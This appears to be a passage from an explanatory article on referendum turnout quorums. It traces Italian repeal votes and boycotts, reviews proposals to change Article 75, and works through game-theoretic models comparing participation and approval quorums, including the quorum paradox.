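The same proposal on the list vote went back to voters in May 2000, thirteen months after it had narrowly failed. Yes votes fell from 21.2 million to 11.6 million, while No votes rose from 2.0 million to 2.6 million. Millions of former supporters had stayed at home, perhaps because they were discouraged and perhaps because party backing was weak. Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia, for example, had not supported its ally's drive for signatures. Deliberate abstention by opponents cannot explain the fall in Yes votes.

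On the same day in 2000, Italians voted on a proposal to loosen the rules on dismissing workers. Opponents did turn out for this question, and they won by 9.8 million votes to 4.9 million, but turnout was still only 32.5%. This was the only failed question before 2025 on which No received more votes than Yes.

General disaffection explains part of the fall in turnout at repeal votes but not its timing. Turnout at repeal votes fell by 27 points between 1995 and 1997, when more than 80% of Italians still voted in general elections. General election turnout later fell from 81% in 2001 to 64% in 2022, but turnout at repeal votes was similar in 2000 (32%) and 2025 (30%). The decline in general election turnout matters mainly because boycott organisers now need to persuade fewer people to abstain.

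Difficult questions do not seem to explain the low turnout either. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* covers the June 2025 vote, which had four questions on labour law and one on halving the residence period for citizenship from ten years to five. Commentators thought the labour questions highly technical and the citizenship question easy to understand, but Poggi notes that almost the same number of people voted on all five. She concludes that the real choice is whether to go to the polling station at all. Many politicians from the governing parties had urged people not to go, while the main opposition parties campaigned for participation. Turnout among residents of Italy was 30.6%, a little above the 27.3% average for repeal votes since 2000, excluding 2011. The boycott campaign therefore caused no unusual drop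 in turnout, which was already normally far below the quorum.

### Constitutional referendums, which have no quorum

Amendments to the constitution follow Article 138, which requires each house of parliament to approve the text twice. An amendment that wins two thirds of each house takes effect directly. If it wins only an absolute majority, 500,000 voters, five regional councils or one fifth of the members of either house can call a referendum, and the result counts at any turnout. According to Il Post, constitutional referendums have no quorum because they come at the end of a slow parliamentary process and give voters an additional check on it. Repeal votes have one, it says, because they can undo a law that parliament has already passed, and the drafters did not want a minority to have that power.

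Changing the constitution can therefore take fewer votes than changing an ordinary law. In October 2001, a reform of regional government passed with 10.4 million Yes votes on a turnout of 34%. In 2005, 10.8 million Yes votes were not enough to remove a clause from the law on assisted reproduction.

Opponents of a constitutional amendment have to vote to defeat it, and they have often won. In 2006, 61.3% voted No on a turnout of 52.5%. About 60% of voters rejected another reform in 2016, and about 70% approved a smaller parliament in 2020, according to Bergman and Passarelli's *Protest against the politicians*.

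In March 2026 Giorgia Meloni's government lost a referendum on its constitutional reform of the judiciary. The reform would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors, divided the council that governs them in two and created a new disciplinary court. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) reports a No vote of 53.2% on a turnout of 55.7%. Groppi's *El rechazo de la reforma constitucional sobre la magistratura en Italia* (2026) gives a turnout of 58.9%, which appears to cover only voters in Italy. Both figures are higher than the turnout in any repeal referendum of the previous twenty years, and Ferro attributes the difference simply to the absence of a quorum.

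A repeal vote in June 2022 offers a rough comparison, because one of its questions also concerned the separation of careers. Turnout was 20.9%, and 74% voted Yes. The Yes side lost in 2026 even though its votes rose from at most 8 million to 13.3 million, because No votes rose from at most 2.8 million to 15.1 million. The separation of careers evidently had many more opponents than voted No in 2022.

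Not all of that increase comes from the rule. The 2026 reform covered much more than careers, and critics aimed mainly at its changes to the judicial council. Groppi, who sat on the scientific committee of a No campaign, says the subject at first seemed too technical to interest the public. She credits the later interest to the government's aggressive campaign and the mobilisation of civil society. The 2001 vote also had no quorum, but only a third of the electorate took part, and the parties outside government had barely opposed that reform. Removing the quorum gives opponents a reason to vote, but they also need a campaign that persuades them to do so.

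### Proposals to change the quorum

Two days after the 2005 vote, two senators introduced a bill to amend Article 75 of the constitution (Senato della Repubblica, *Modifiche all'articolo 75 della Costituzione, in materia di referendum abrogativo*, 2005). They cited an abstention rate of about 75% and a widespread opinion that the referendum had worn out. In February 2019 the Chamber passed on first reading a bill that would have changed the turnout requirement, but it did not become law (Camera dei deputati, 2019).

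Augusto Barbera and Stefano Ceccanti, among others, have proposed setting the quorum at half plus one of the number of people who voted in the last general election. Turnout in 2022 was 64%, so the quorum would now be about 32% of eligible voters. Poggi thinks the idea is worth discussing. She argues that too high a quorum makes the referendum useless, while too low a quorum, or none, would detach it from the parliamentary system that the drafters meant it to correct.

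In June 2025 three senators from the Five Star Movement, an opposition party, proposed a turnout quorum of one third of registered voters in *Modifica all'articolo 75 della Costituzione in materia di quorum* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). They complained that people in government had recommended abstention and then celebrated the result.

Neither change would have made the June 2025 vote that prompted the new debate valid, because turnout was 29.9%. At the turnouts in the table, any quorum from one third to two fifths, the level the subcommittee chose in 1947, would have validated the same four failed questions, three from 1990 and one from 1999. This assumes that people would have behaved the same way under a lower quorum, which is doubtful.

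A citizens' bill that reached the Senate in November 2025 would abolish the quorum. The explanatory text of *Modifica all'articolo 75, quarto comma, della Costituzione, per abolire il quorum* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025) argues that a lower quorum would still let opponents boycott the vote and give them an even stronger reason to do so. Maniquet and Morelli's model suggests that a lower quorum would instead weaken that reason. In the model, as long as supporters cannot reach the quorum alone, outnumbered opponents always do best to abstain if they make up less than about a quarter of the electorate under the current quorum, or less than about a sixth under a quorum of one third.

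The citizens' bill has a stronger argument about the electoral register. Italians abroad count in full towards the number of voters needed, but on average only about 20% of them vote. As a rough indication of the effect, including voters abroad lowered turnout by about three points in March 2026.

Ferro would replace the participation quorum with an approval quorum, so that opponents would have no reason to stay at home.

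None of these proposals had succeeded by late 2026. The Five Star bill went to the Senate's constitutional affairs committee in July 2025, but the committee had not begun to examine it by mid-March 2026. In November 2026, Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026), a general explainer from an online newspaper, reported that no such bill had ever obtained the majority it needed. The article wrongly excludes blank ballots from the quorum, but it agrees with the Senate's record on this point. An amendment to Article 75 would have to follow the procedure in Article 138. If it passed parliament with less than a two-thirds majority, it could be put to a referendum, which would have no quorum.

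## The quorum paradox

Only about a quarter of Italy's registered voters took part in the 2005 repeal votes on assisted reproduction, but 52.5% voted in 2006 on a constitutional reform, which had no quorum. In an early draft of their paper, written between the two votes, Herrera and Mattozzi asked whether turnout in 2005 would have passed 50% without the 50% quorum. Comparing the two votes cannot settle this, because they concerned different subjects and only 34% had voted on the constitutional reform of 2001. In theory, though, a quorum can push turnout below the required level when it would otherwise have exceeded it. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox.

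The no-show paradox concerns one voter's choice under a fixed rule, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. The quorum paradox compares total turnout with and without a quorum, once parties and voters have adjusted to each rule. The Council of Europe's example contains both, because the few opponents do better by staying at home, and turnout then falls below a quorum that would have been met if they had voted.

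Either paradox can occur without the other. Opponents may stay at home without bringing turnout below the quorum. Turnout can also collapse because a party has stopped campaigning, even if no voter considers whether her own vote would backfire. This happens in Herrera and Mattozzi's model, where voters ignore the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi claim that an approval quorum lowers turnout in the same way, even though no opponent harms her side by voting under such a rule. The next section examines this claim.

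### Two parties and their budgets

Maniquet and Morelli's model has no campaigns, but in Herrera and Mattozzi's mobilisation model, turnout depends on how much parties spend to bring out their supporters. One party wants a reform and the other defends the status quo. They choose their budgets at the same time, R for the reform party and S for the status quo party. Winning is worth B to either party (B no longer stands for blank ballots), and neither gets back what it has spent.

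Each voter supports one side and has a cost of voting, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A party that spends x gives its supporters a benefit p(x) from voting. The benefit rises with spending, but each further unit adds less. A supporter of the reform votes if p(R) exceeds her cost. If p(R) is 0.6, the 60% of reform supporters with the lowest costs vote. Status quo supporters decide the same way, using p(S).

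The parties do not know what share z of the electorate favours the reform, and both consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The reform receives votes from a share z·p(R) of the electorate, and the status quo from a share (1 − z)·p(S). With a participation quorum q (the t of the earlier formulas), the reform passes if it has more votes than the status quo and their combined share is at least q.

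### A worked example

Herrera and Mattozzi set B = 4 and p(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where p(x) is the share of a party's supporters who vote when the party spends x. A party that spends nothing brings out none of its supporters, one that spends 0.69 brings out half, and one that spends 1.39 brings out three quarters.

Without a quorum, the reform passes if z exceeds p(S)/(p(R) + p(S)). Since all values of z are equally likely, the probability of this is p(R)/(p(R) + p(S)). The reform party chooses R to maximise 4p(R)/(p(R) + p(S)) − R. It stops spending when one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected gain:

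4p′(R)p(S) = (p(R) + p(S))².

The status quo party faces the same problem with the roles reversed, so both parties spend the same amount and the condition reduces to p′(R) = p(R), or e^(−R) = 1 − e^(−R). This gives R = ln 2, about 0.69. Half of each camp votes, so turnout is 50% whatever z is. Each side wins with probability 0.50, and each party's expected payoff is 4 × 0.50 − 0.69 = 1.31.

With a quorum, the status quo party can also win by spending nothing. None of its supporters then vote, and the reform passes only if the reform party's supporters meet the quorum alone. If the reform party still spends 0.69, its votes come to z/2, which is below q whenever z is below 2q. The status quo party then wins with probability 2q, and its payoff is 8q. This exceeds the 1.31 it gets when both parties campaign once q is above 0.1634. Below that level, both parties do better to campaign, so the quorum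 changes nothing.

Once the status quo party stays out, there are no No votes, and the reform party needs only to reach the quorum. It succeeds if z·p(R) ≥ q, which has probability 1 − q/p(R). On average half the electorate favours the reform, so expected turnout is p(R)/2. The reform party now maximises 4(1 − q/p(R)) − R, which gives

4q·p′(R) = p(R)².

With u = e^(−R), this becomes (1 − u)² = 4qu, whose solution is u = 1 + 2q − 2√(q(1 + q)). For q = 0.25, u is 0.382, so the party spends 0.96 and brings out 61.8% of its supporters. Expected turnout is 0.31, and the reform passes with probability 1 − 0.25/0.618, or 0.595, which Herrera and Mattozzi give as 0.59. The rest of the table uses the same formulas. Herrera and Mattozzi do not list the rows for 0.17 and one third.

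| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Probability that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 0.1634 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| One third | 0 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Above 0.491 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the quorum rises, the reform party must spend more for a smaller chance of winning. At a quorum of 0.491, it would have to spend 1.31 for about a one in three chance of winning 4, and that chance is also worth 1.31. Above that quorum the party gives up, and expected turnout drops from about 36% to zero.

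When the quorum is in a very narrow band just above 0.1634, no pair of fixed budgets is stable. If the reform party spends 0.69, the status quo party does better to stay out. The reform party then has a reason to spend more, but against that higher spending the status quo party does better to campaign. Herrera and Mattozzi find an equilibrium here in which the status quo party randomizes between campaigning and staying out. As the quorum rises through the band, the probability of staying out goes from 0 to 1.

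### Turnout below a quorum it would have met

A quorum of 40% lowers expected turnout from 50% to 35%, which is the quorum paradox. Because each further unit of spending brings out fewer people, the reform party does not make up for the opponents who stay home. Even if it brought out all its supporters, expected turnout would only return to 50%.

The paradox concerns expected turnout. Actual turnout varies with z, the share of the electorate that favours the reform. At a quorum of 0.40, the reform party brings out 70% of its supporters and opponents abstain, so turnout can be anything from zero to 70%. It reaches 40% only if at least 57% of the electorate favours the reform, so a reform with 55% support fails.

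Since expected turnout is p(R)/2, the reform's chance of passing equals 1 − q/(2 × expected turnout). In the early draft of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi use this to show that, while the status quo party stays out, expected turnout is above the quorum exactly when the reform is more likely to pass than to fail. In the example, expected turnout equals the quorum, and the reform is as likely to pass as to fail, at a quorum of one third, so the paradox occurs at every quorum from one third to one half.

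Higher stakes widen the range of quorums that produce the paradox. With this p(x), turnout without a quorum is B/(B + 4), and a boycott brings expected turnout below the quorum once q exceeds B/(2B + 4). If B is 16, 80% of the electorate would vote without a quorum, but any quorum between 44% and 80% would leave expected turnout below it. Herrera and Mattozzi prove that, for any p(x) that rises and flattens in the way described, a quorum high enough to change the parties' behaviour lowers expected turnout, and some quorums produce the paradox if the stakes are high enough.

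Their list of real votes shows the lopsided results one would expect if the status quo party had stayed out. In Colombia, which requires a turnout of 25%, voters voted on fifteen questions in 2003. The question on who may stand for office passed with 93.3% in favour on a turnout of 25.1%. The other fourteen failed with about 90% in favour and a turnout of 23.4%. In such votes it is clear which side will have more votes, but not whether turnout will reach the quorum. The results cannot show the paradox itself, because nobody knows how many Colombians would have voted without a quorum.

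### When a quorum helps the reform

In the example, any participation quorum between 0.1634 and one third raises the reform's chance of passing, even though it adds a requirement. At 0.17 the chance is 69%, compared with 50% without a quorum. This happens because the status quo party gives up its own votes, and the reform party's voters alone are enough to meet such a low quorum most of the time.

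The status quo party accepts the lower chance of winning because it spends nothing on campaigning. At a quorum of 0.25 it wins with probability 0.405, for a payoff of 1.62, compared with 1.31 without a quorum. The reform party also gains, with 1.42. Herrera and Mattozzi put the status quo party's payoff at this quorum below 1.3, but that is inconsistent with their own probabilities. At a quorum of 0.17 the status quo party is worse off than without one, with 1.23. It would prefer no quorum, but because the reform party now spends 0.80, campaigning would give it an even lower payoff than staying out.

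At a quorum of 0.25, with the reform party spending 0.96, a small campaign would be the status quo party's worst choice. If the party brought out 16% of its supporters, the reform's chance of passing would rise from about 60% to about 80%, because those No votes would help to meet the quorum without being enough to win. The party would have to spend 0.54 and bring out 42% of its supporters just to return the reform's chance to what it would have been without a status quo campaign. The incentive behind the no-show paradox applies here to a party's whole campaign.

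The quorum also lets the less popular side win. Without one, both parties bring out the same share of their supporters, so the side with more supporters always wins. With a quorum of 0.25, the reform passes if 40.5% of the electorate favours it and the rest oppose it. With a quorum of 0.40, it fails unless 57% favour it. The reform is more likely than not to pass exactly when expected turnout is above the quorum. A quorum that makes one party stay out therefore cannot achieve both of the aims usually given for it, which are to bring expected turnout up to the quorum and to make the reform less likely to pass than before.

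Herrera and Mattozzi add that a quorum's effect on voters' welfare is ambiguous. The majority does not always get its way, but fewer people go to the trouble of voting. The parties also spend less in total, 0.96 with a quorum of 0.25 compared with 1.39 without one.

### Why the quorum must be less than half the target

Suppose lawmakers want a result to count only if the question interests enough people to produce a 50% turnout when both sides campaign. Setting the quorum at 50% is a mistake, because the quorum itself affects whether both sides campaign. Herrera and Mattozzi show that the quorum must be less than half the target turnout.

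When both parties spend the same amount, each brings out the same share of its supporters, and that share is also the turnout. If the status quo party withdraws, expected turnout falls by half. A quorum at half the target would then give the status quo party an even chance of winning without spending anything, and campaigning also gives it an even chance but costs money. So the quorum must be lower still, by enough to make the free option worse. For the example's p(x) and a target T, it should be

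T/2 + (1 − T)ln(1 − T)/4.

A target of 50% gives a quorum of 16%, the point in the example at which the status quo party stops campaigning. A target of 40% gives 12%, and a target of 80% gives 32%. With the quorum set this way, the status quo party stays out only if turnout would have been below the target anyway.

This correction removes the paradox but gives up much of what a quorum is supposed to guarantee. Suppose the target is 40%, so that the quorum is 12%, and the stakes are B = 2.5, somewhat lower than in the example. Without a quorum, both parties would campaign and turnout would be 38%, a little below the target. Under the 12% quorum, the status quo party stays out, expected turnout falls to 21%, and the reform passes with a probability of about 0.71. Lawmakers who wanted to invalidate decisions of little interest to the public would see most of them pass, on a smaller turnout than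 without a quorum.

A supermajority cannot exactly replace the quorum either. Herrera and Mattozzi show that the supermajority with the same effect as the quorum would have to change with the stakes.

### Stakes and uncertainty

The model assumes equal stakes and a uniform distribution of support, which make it easy to solve, but its main result at a 50% quorum requires neither. If the status quo party campaigns, it wins when z is below p(S)/(p(R) + p(S)). If it stays out, it wins when z is below q/p(R). With q = 0.5, q/p(R) is always larger, because p(R) and p(S) are below 1. Staying out therefore wins whenever campaigning would, and in some other cases, and it costs nothing, whatever the stakes and however z is distributed. Unequal stakes do affect how much the reform party spends. The early draft does not solve that case, but Herrera and Mattozzi take it up in a later working paper.

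At lower quorums the parties' expectations matter somewhat more. Herrera and Mattozzi consider distributions that slope towards one side. A status quo party that expects to have a majority keeps campaigning up to a higher quorum, because its spending reaches more people. The change is small. In the example, the party stops campaigning at a quorum of 0.163 if all values of z are equally likely, 0.175 under the distribution most favourable to the status quo, and 0.138 under the one most favourable to the reform.

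### Voters who would vote anyway

Italy's quorum is 50%, so the model implies that defenders of an existing law should never have campaigned there. But they did campaign from 1974 to 1985, and they won every vote. The model wrongly assumes that nobody votes if the parties spend nothing. Many Italians voted out of habit or duty, so a party could not keep turnout below 50% by not campaigning.

The model can include such voters by making p(0) positive, and Herrera and Mattozzi note that both parties may then campaign even under a quorum above 50%. If 40% of each camp would vote unprompted in the example, turnout without a quorum is still 50%, but the status quo party campaigns under any quorum up to about 44.5%, instead of 16.3%. Not campaigning becomes worthwhile only if the quorum lies in the narrow range between those people's turnout and normal turnout.

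Raising B to 16 brings the example closer to Italy, with turnout of 80% when there is no quorum. If 60% of each camp would vote unprompted, the status quo party campaigns under any quorum up to 69%, so Italy's 50% quorum would not affect its behaviour. If only 20% would, the party stops campaigning once the quorum reaches 45%, so a 50% quorum leads to a boycott. Turnout is 80% in both cases when both parties campaign, so a weaker habit of voting could make boycotts worthwhile before turnout at general elections fell. Events in Italy in the 1990s followed roughly this order. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many Italians would have voted without any campaign.

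Parties in the model can bring out their own supporters but cannot ask them to stay at home, as Cardinal Camillo Ruini asked Catholics to do in 2005. Such an appeal could reduce the number of people who vote from habit and make a boycott easier. The basic model also leaves out how one party's campaign affects the other's supporters. Herrera and Mattozzi discuss this case but do not fully solve it. If the reform party's campaign also discourages opponents, turnout falls further and the status quo party stays out more often. If it alarms opponents into voting, the results hold as long as the effect is limited. A boycott would fail if the reform party could bring out enough opponents by itself.

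### Voters who think for themselves

Voters in a mobilisation model respond to campaigns and never consider whether their votes are needed. *Participation quorum when voting is costly* (Matveenko, Valei and Vorobyev, 2022) uses a model without campaigns, in which each voter compares the cost of voting with the probability that her vote decides the result. In this model, a stricter quorum lowers turnout when support for the status quo is high and raises it when that support is low.

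A case with three voters, all in favour of the reform, shows how a quorum can raise turnout. Winning is worth 1 to each of them, voting costs 0.1, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each votes with probability v. Without a quorum, one vote is enough to win, so a voter's own vote matters only if the other two stay at home, when it raises the chance of winning from one half to one. She is indifferent between voting and not voting when 0.5(1 − v)² = 0.1, which gives v = 0.55. Under a quorum of two votes, her vote matters only if exactly one of the others votes. She is then indifferent when 2v(1 − v) = 0.1, and the stable solution is v = 0.95. The quorum raises expected turnout from 55% to 95% because one vote is no longer enough to win. This result requires supporters to expect each other to vote, since none of them would vote if she thought the others would stay at home.

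The quorum paradox therefore arises only when the status quo side is large enough for its absence to matter. The two kinds of model agree more closely on the reform's chances. Matveenko and colleagues also find that a stricter quorum can make the status quo less likely to win. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, describe two kinds of stable outcome in this type of model. Supporters of the status quo either abstain altogether, as they do when a party stays out, or vote with some positive probability. The three also conclude from their review of earlier work that quorums can help supporters of change to coordinate but are more likely to reduce turnout than to raise it.

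A quorum would be easier to justify if turnout did not respond to the rule. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) take the flow of votes as given and ask when a planner who wants to follow the majority has seen enough votes to decide. The best rule requires a lead that depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, so solving this statistical problem produces a kind of quorum. They tested the rule on referendums held by Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote online. With an error tolerance of 2%, it would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of a 28-day voting period.

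The derivation assumes that when people vote does not depend on how they vote, so early voters are a fair sample of everyone else. A boycott breaks this assumption. In Herrera and Mattozzi's example with a quorum of 0.25, every ballot is a Yes even when 59% of the electorate is opposed, and a planner who treated the ballots as a fair sample would conclude that almost everyone was in favour. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Polkadot's members already vote under a rule similar to theirs, so the Polkadot data should reflect the incentives it creates. That is some reassurance about Polkadot, but not about a national referendum in which one party has asked its supporters to stay at home.

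## Approval quorums

An approval quorum counts only Yes votes, so an opponent who votes No cannot help to meet it. In the running example, with 1,000,000 registered voters, a 25% approval quorum requires 250,000 Yes votes. The Yes side has 280,000, so it meets the quorum however many opponents turn out.

| Yes votes | No votes | 50% participation quorum | 25% approval quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 170,000 | Fails | Passes |
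| 280,000 | 230,000 | Passes | Passes |
| 280,000 | 290,000 | Fails | Fails |

Under the approval quorum, additional No votes can defeat the proposal but can never help it pass. With 240,000 Yes votes, it would fail no matter how many people voted No.

Under an approval quorum, an opponent of a proposal never harms her cause by voting No. Let Y and N be the numbers of Yes and No votes that everyone else casts, and suppose a tie leaves the status quo in place. Her No vote changes the result only if Y meets the quorum and N = Y − 1, and then it defeats the proposal. In every other case her vote has no effect, and much of the disagreement among theorists comes from how they treat such votes.

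### Free votes and sincere voting

Maniquet and Morelli apply this reasoning to the model described earlier, in which voting is free and the number of people able to vote varies at random. For an opponent, abstaining is never better than voting against the proposal and is sometimes worse, which makes it a weakly dominated strategy. Abstaining is likewise weakly dominated for supporters. If nobody chooses a dominated strategy, the only equilibrium is sincere voting, in which everyone with a preference votes for what she wants. In a large electorate the random variation is small compared with the totals, so the proposal passes almost exactly when its supporters outnumber its opponents and are numerous enough to meet the quorum.

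They then ask which rule a cautious lawmaker should choose. One kind of lawmaker wants a reform to pass only if its supporters outnumber its opponents and enough people care either way. Another wants it to pass only if enough people favour it, whatever the rest think. Suppose the first requires 50% of the electorate to have a view and the second requires 25% to be in favour. They would disagree about a reform on which only 30% of the electorate has a view and 99% of that group is in favour. An approval quorum gives the second lawmaker what she wants. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that it also serves the first lawmaker at least as well as a participation quorum does.

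The theorem compares the two rules at the same percentage, for example 25%, the participation quorum that Maniquet and Morelli report for Azerbaijan. Suppose a lawmaker wants at least 25% of the electorate to have a view.

- If 35% favour a reform and 40% oppose it, she wants it to fail. Under an approval quorum everyone votes and it fails. Under a participation quorum there is also an equilibrium in which the opponents stay at home and the reform passes.
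- If 20% favour it and 15% oppose it, she wants it to pass. Under a participation quorum the opponents can defeat it by staying at home. Under a 25% approval quorum it fails for certain, because its supporters are too few.

The approval quorum is better in the first case and no better in the second. Maniquet and Morelli count a rule as satisfactory only if every equilibrium produces the result the lawmaker wants, because, they argue, a cautious designer should avoid rules that can produce the wrong result. By that test, if all combinations of support and opposition were equally likely, a 25% participation quorum could produce the wrong result in about 15.6% of them and a 25% approval quorum in about 3.1%.

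A lawmaker who trusts voters to find the better equilibrium could reasonably prefer the participation quorum, because in the second case it also allows an equilibrium in which the opponents vote and the reform passes. A 25% approval quorum rules that result out. Much of the theorem also depends on the first case, which Maniquet and Morelli themselves consider plausible mainly when supporters only just exceed the quorum.

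At 50% the first case cannot arise, so the two rules fail in exactly the same cases. Maniquet and Morelli still recommend the approval quorum at that level, because not everyone will agree that legitimacy depends on participation.

For a country like Italy, however, the natural replacement for a 50% participation quorum is a 25% approval quorum, not a 50% one. Leaving blank ballots aside, a proposal that wins at 50% turnout needs Yes votes from just over a quarter of the electorate. A 25% approval quorum keeps this minimum, so every proposal that passes under the participation quorum also meets the approval quorum.

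If people vote sincerely, a 25% approval quorum never blocks a reform that a lawmaker with a 50% participation target wants. Its only mistakes are to pass reforms the lawmaker would reject, such as one on which 30% of people have a view and almost all of them support it. By the same measure as before, it gives the wrong result in 6.25% of the possible combinations, compared with 12.5% for a 50% quorum of either kind. This comparison follows from Maniquet and Morelli's definitions, but their theorem does not cover it.

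They extend the argument to citizens who don't know whether a reform would benefit them. Suppose the approval quorum is 20%. Committed supporters make up 10% of the electorate, 5% know whether the reform is good, and 40% want to decide correctly but don't know. Informed citizens vote Yes if the reform is good and No if it is bad. If one in five of the uninformed votes Yes and the rest abstain, a good reform receives 10 + 5 + 8 = 23% and passes, while a bad one receives 18% and fails. If committed supporters make up 25%, the uninformed should instead vote No with probability 0.625, which adds 25% of the electorate to the No side. A good reform then wins 30 to 25, and a bad one loses 25 to 30.

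In both examples the outcome is the one that fully informed voters would have chosen. But to reach it, people who know little about the subject must know the size of each group and settle on the right probability of voting. The result on sincere voting is much less demanding, because an opponent who knows her own preference does not need to predict what anyone else will do.

### Parties that pay for turnout

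Herrera and Mattozzi, by contrast, state that their whole analysis of participation quorums also applies to approval quorums, and in an early draft they say that the two rules always result in the same equilibria. If so, an approval quorum can produce the quorum paradox too.

The reason is that the status quo party gains the same by not campaigning under either rule. In the basic model, nobody votes unless a party brings them out, so without a status quo campaign there are no No votes. Turnout then equals the number of Yes votes, and the reform fails under either rule if that number is below the quorum. When both parties campaign in equilibrium, the quorum is too low to affect the result under either rule.

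The earlier example's results for a 25% participation quorum therefore also apply to a 25% approval quorum. The rules differ only in the effect of a small status quo campaign, which helps the reform pass under a participation quorum but only wastes money under an approval quorum. The party avoids a small campaign in both cases, so it behaves the same way under either rule.

This equivalence depends on the assumption that nobody votes from habit. In one variation, 40% of each camp would vote without any campaign. If both parties campaign, each spends 0.18 and half of each camp votes. The status quo party's payoff is then 4 × 0.5 − 0.18 = 1.82, the same as a 45.4% chance of winning without spending anything. Under an approval quorum a, the party wins without campaigning if the Yes votes fall short of the quorum, which has probability 2a when half of the reform's supporters vote. It therefore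 stops campaigning once a exceeds 22.7%. Under a participation quorum, it keeps campaigning until the quorum reaches about 44.5%, because its own habitual voters help to meet the quorum.

An approval quorum gives the status quo party a stronger reason to stay out of the campaign than a participation quorum of the same percentage. The two rules have roughly the same effect when the approval quorum is half the size of the participation quorum. In a mobilisation model, replacing a 50% participation quorum with a 25% approval quorum may change campaigns very little.

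Maniquet and Morelli accept that the advantage they find disappears if parties decide who votes. They add that the quorum rules are also hard to tell apart in models of ethical voting, in which each side's supporters follow the strategy that is best for their group, as though a leader had coordinated them. Their theorem applies to people who decide individually whether to vote.

### Voters who pay for their own votes

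In a paper circulated in 2023 and published in 2025, Vorobyev and colleagues compare the two quorums in a costly-voting model like the one in the previous section, where people decide for themselves whether to vote but may find voting a nuisance. They compute equilibria for small electorates because the equations have no general solution, and they illustrate their findings with seven and ten voters.

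Apart from the trivial case in which nobody votes, an equilibrium is called an abstention equilibrium if all status quo supporters stay at home, and a coordination equilibrium if they vote with positive probability.

An abstention equilibrium can arise under either rule, for a reason that does not depend on No votes helping the reform pass. Suppose the approval quorum is three Yes votes and an opponent expects all other opponents to stay at home. If three or more supporters vote, the reform still wins by at least two votes after one No vote. If fewer than three vote, the reform fails anyway. The No vote cannot change the result, so any inconvenience in voting is enough to keep the opponent at home.

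Without a quorum, supporters who faced no opposition would have little reason to turn out in large numbers, so a lone opponent might be able to tie the vote. The quorum requires three votes in favor, which a lone opponent cannot match. An approval quorum can therefore discourage opponents from voting even though their votes never help the proposal pass. Vorobyev and colleagues prove that supporters vote at the same rate under both rules when all opponents abstain, so these equilibria are identical.

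In Maniquet and Morelli's model, an opponent's vote cannot change the result either if everyone else on her side stays away. She votes anyway because voting takes no effort and her vote could help if the others voted after all. When they discuss the effort of voting, they conclude that the comparison between the rules still holds, since an approval quorum gives opponents no incentive to abstain. An approval quorum does remove the risk that an opponent's vote will help complete the quorum, but their argument overlooks opponents who abstain because voting takes effort and their votes will not matter.

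Vorobyev and colleagues find that, in coordination equilibria, turnout and welfare differ little between approval and participation quorums. The rules differ more in how often such equilibria exist. With ten voters, a quorum of three and fairly even support, opponents may vote under either rule if the cost of voting is 1% or 13% of the value of winning, but only under the participation quorum if it is 15%.

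A participation quorum can bring out opponents of a reform who would stay at home under an approval quorum. If the other voters cast two Yes votes and one No, a participation quorum of three is already met, and another No vote would tie the result. Under an approval quorum of three, the reform has already failed because it has only two Yes votes, so another No vote changes nothing. An approval quorum ensures that a No vote never helps the reform pass, but it also removes some of the cases in which a No vote would help defeat it.

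If the approval quorum is more than half of all eligible voters, any proposal that meets it also has a majority. No votes therefore cannot affect the result, and opponents stay at home if voting takes them any effort.

### Which rule leaves voters better off

Vorobyev and colleagues measure welfare as the average voter's chance of getting her preferred result, minus her burden of voting. When the quorum is at most half of the voters and status quo supporters are not expected to be a majority, the approval quorum does at least as well as the participation quorum. It is more likely to leave the abstention equilibrium as the only equilibrium in which anybody votes. Average welfare is higher in that equilibrium because a minority no longer bears the burden of casting votes that mostly fail and sometimes overturn what most people want. When the quorum is above half, the participation quorum does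 better at most levels of support.

No single threshold is best at every level of support. Since a constitution or a company's rules apply to many votes with different levels of support, Matveenko and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that does the least damage in the worst case. This would be either an approval quorum of about half of all voters or no quorum. Their earlier paper found that having no quorum is never optimal for a known level of support. That finding is compatible with their suggestion because the best quorum for one level of support can be the worst for another.

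The advice about a quorum of half does not transfer easily from ten voters to a national electorate. In the model behind it, everyone votes only if the cost of voting is below a limit that falls as the electorate grows. When support is evenly divided, the limit is about 12% of the value of winning with ten voters, 1.3% with a thousand and 0.04% with a million. A committee of ten may well get five Yes votes, but Lithuania's dual citizenship amendment, which needed Yes votes from the same proportion of registered voters, failed despite winning a large majority of the votes cast.

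The models make different assumptions about who bears the burden of turnout, and each suits some votes better than others. If voting takes little effort, as when a referendum shares a polling day with an election, Maniquet and Morelli's model is a reasonable approximation. If people must make a special trip, an opponent who expects the Yes vote to fall short has little reason to go. If most people vote only when a party contacts them, turnout depends on the party's budget.

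### A clear majority can lose

*Referendums in Europe* (2005), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls an approval quorum "considerably preferable" to a participation quorum, because opponents in a small minority cannot profit from calling on people to abstain. The later Council of Europe code advises against both. It warns that an approval quorum may be so high that change becomes excessively difficult, and that a majority which wins by a substantial margin but misses the quorum will feel deprived of victory without adequate reason. It also notes the same risk of falsified turnout. The code accepts an approval quorum only for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession or a change from a parliamentary to a strongly presidential system.

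How often a majority loses depends on the level of the quorum and on turnout. If a proposal needs Yes votes from a share a of registered voters and turnout is T, it must win a share a/T of the votes cast, or a simple majority if that is larger. The quorum has no effect once turnout reaches 2a. A 25% quorum requires only a simple majority at 50% turnout or more, but 62.5% of the votes at 40% turnout and 83.3% at 30%. When opponents stay at home, the required percentage rises, but the required number of Yes votes stays the same.

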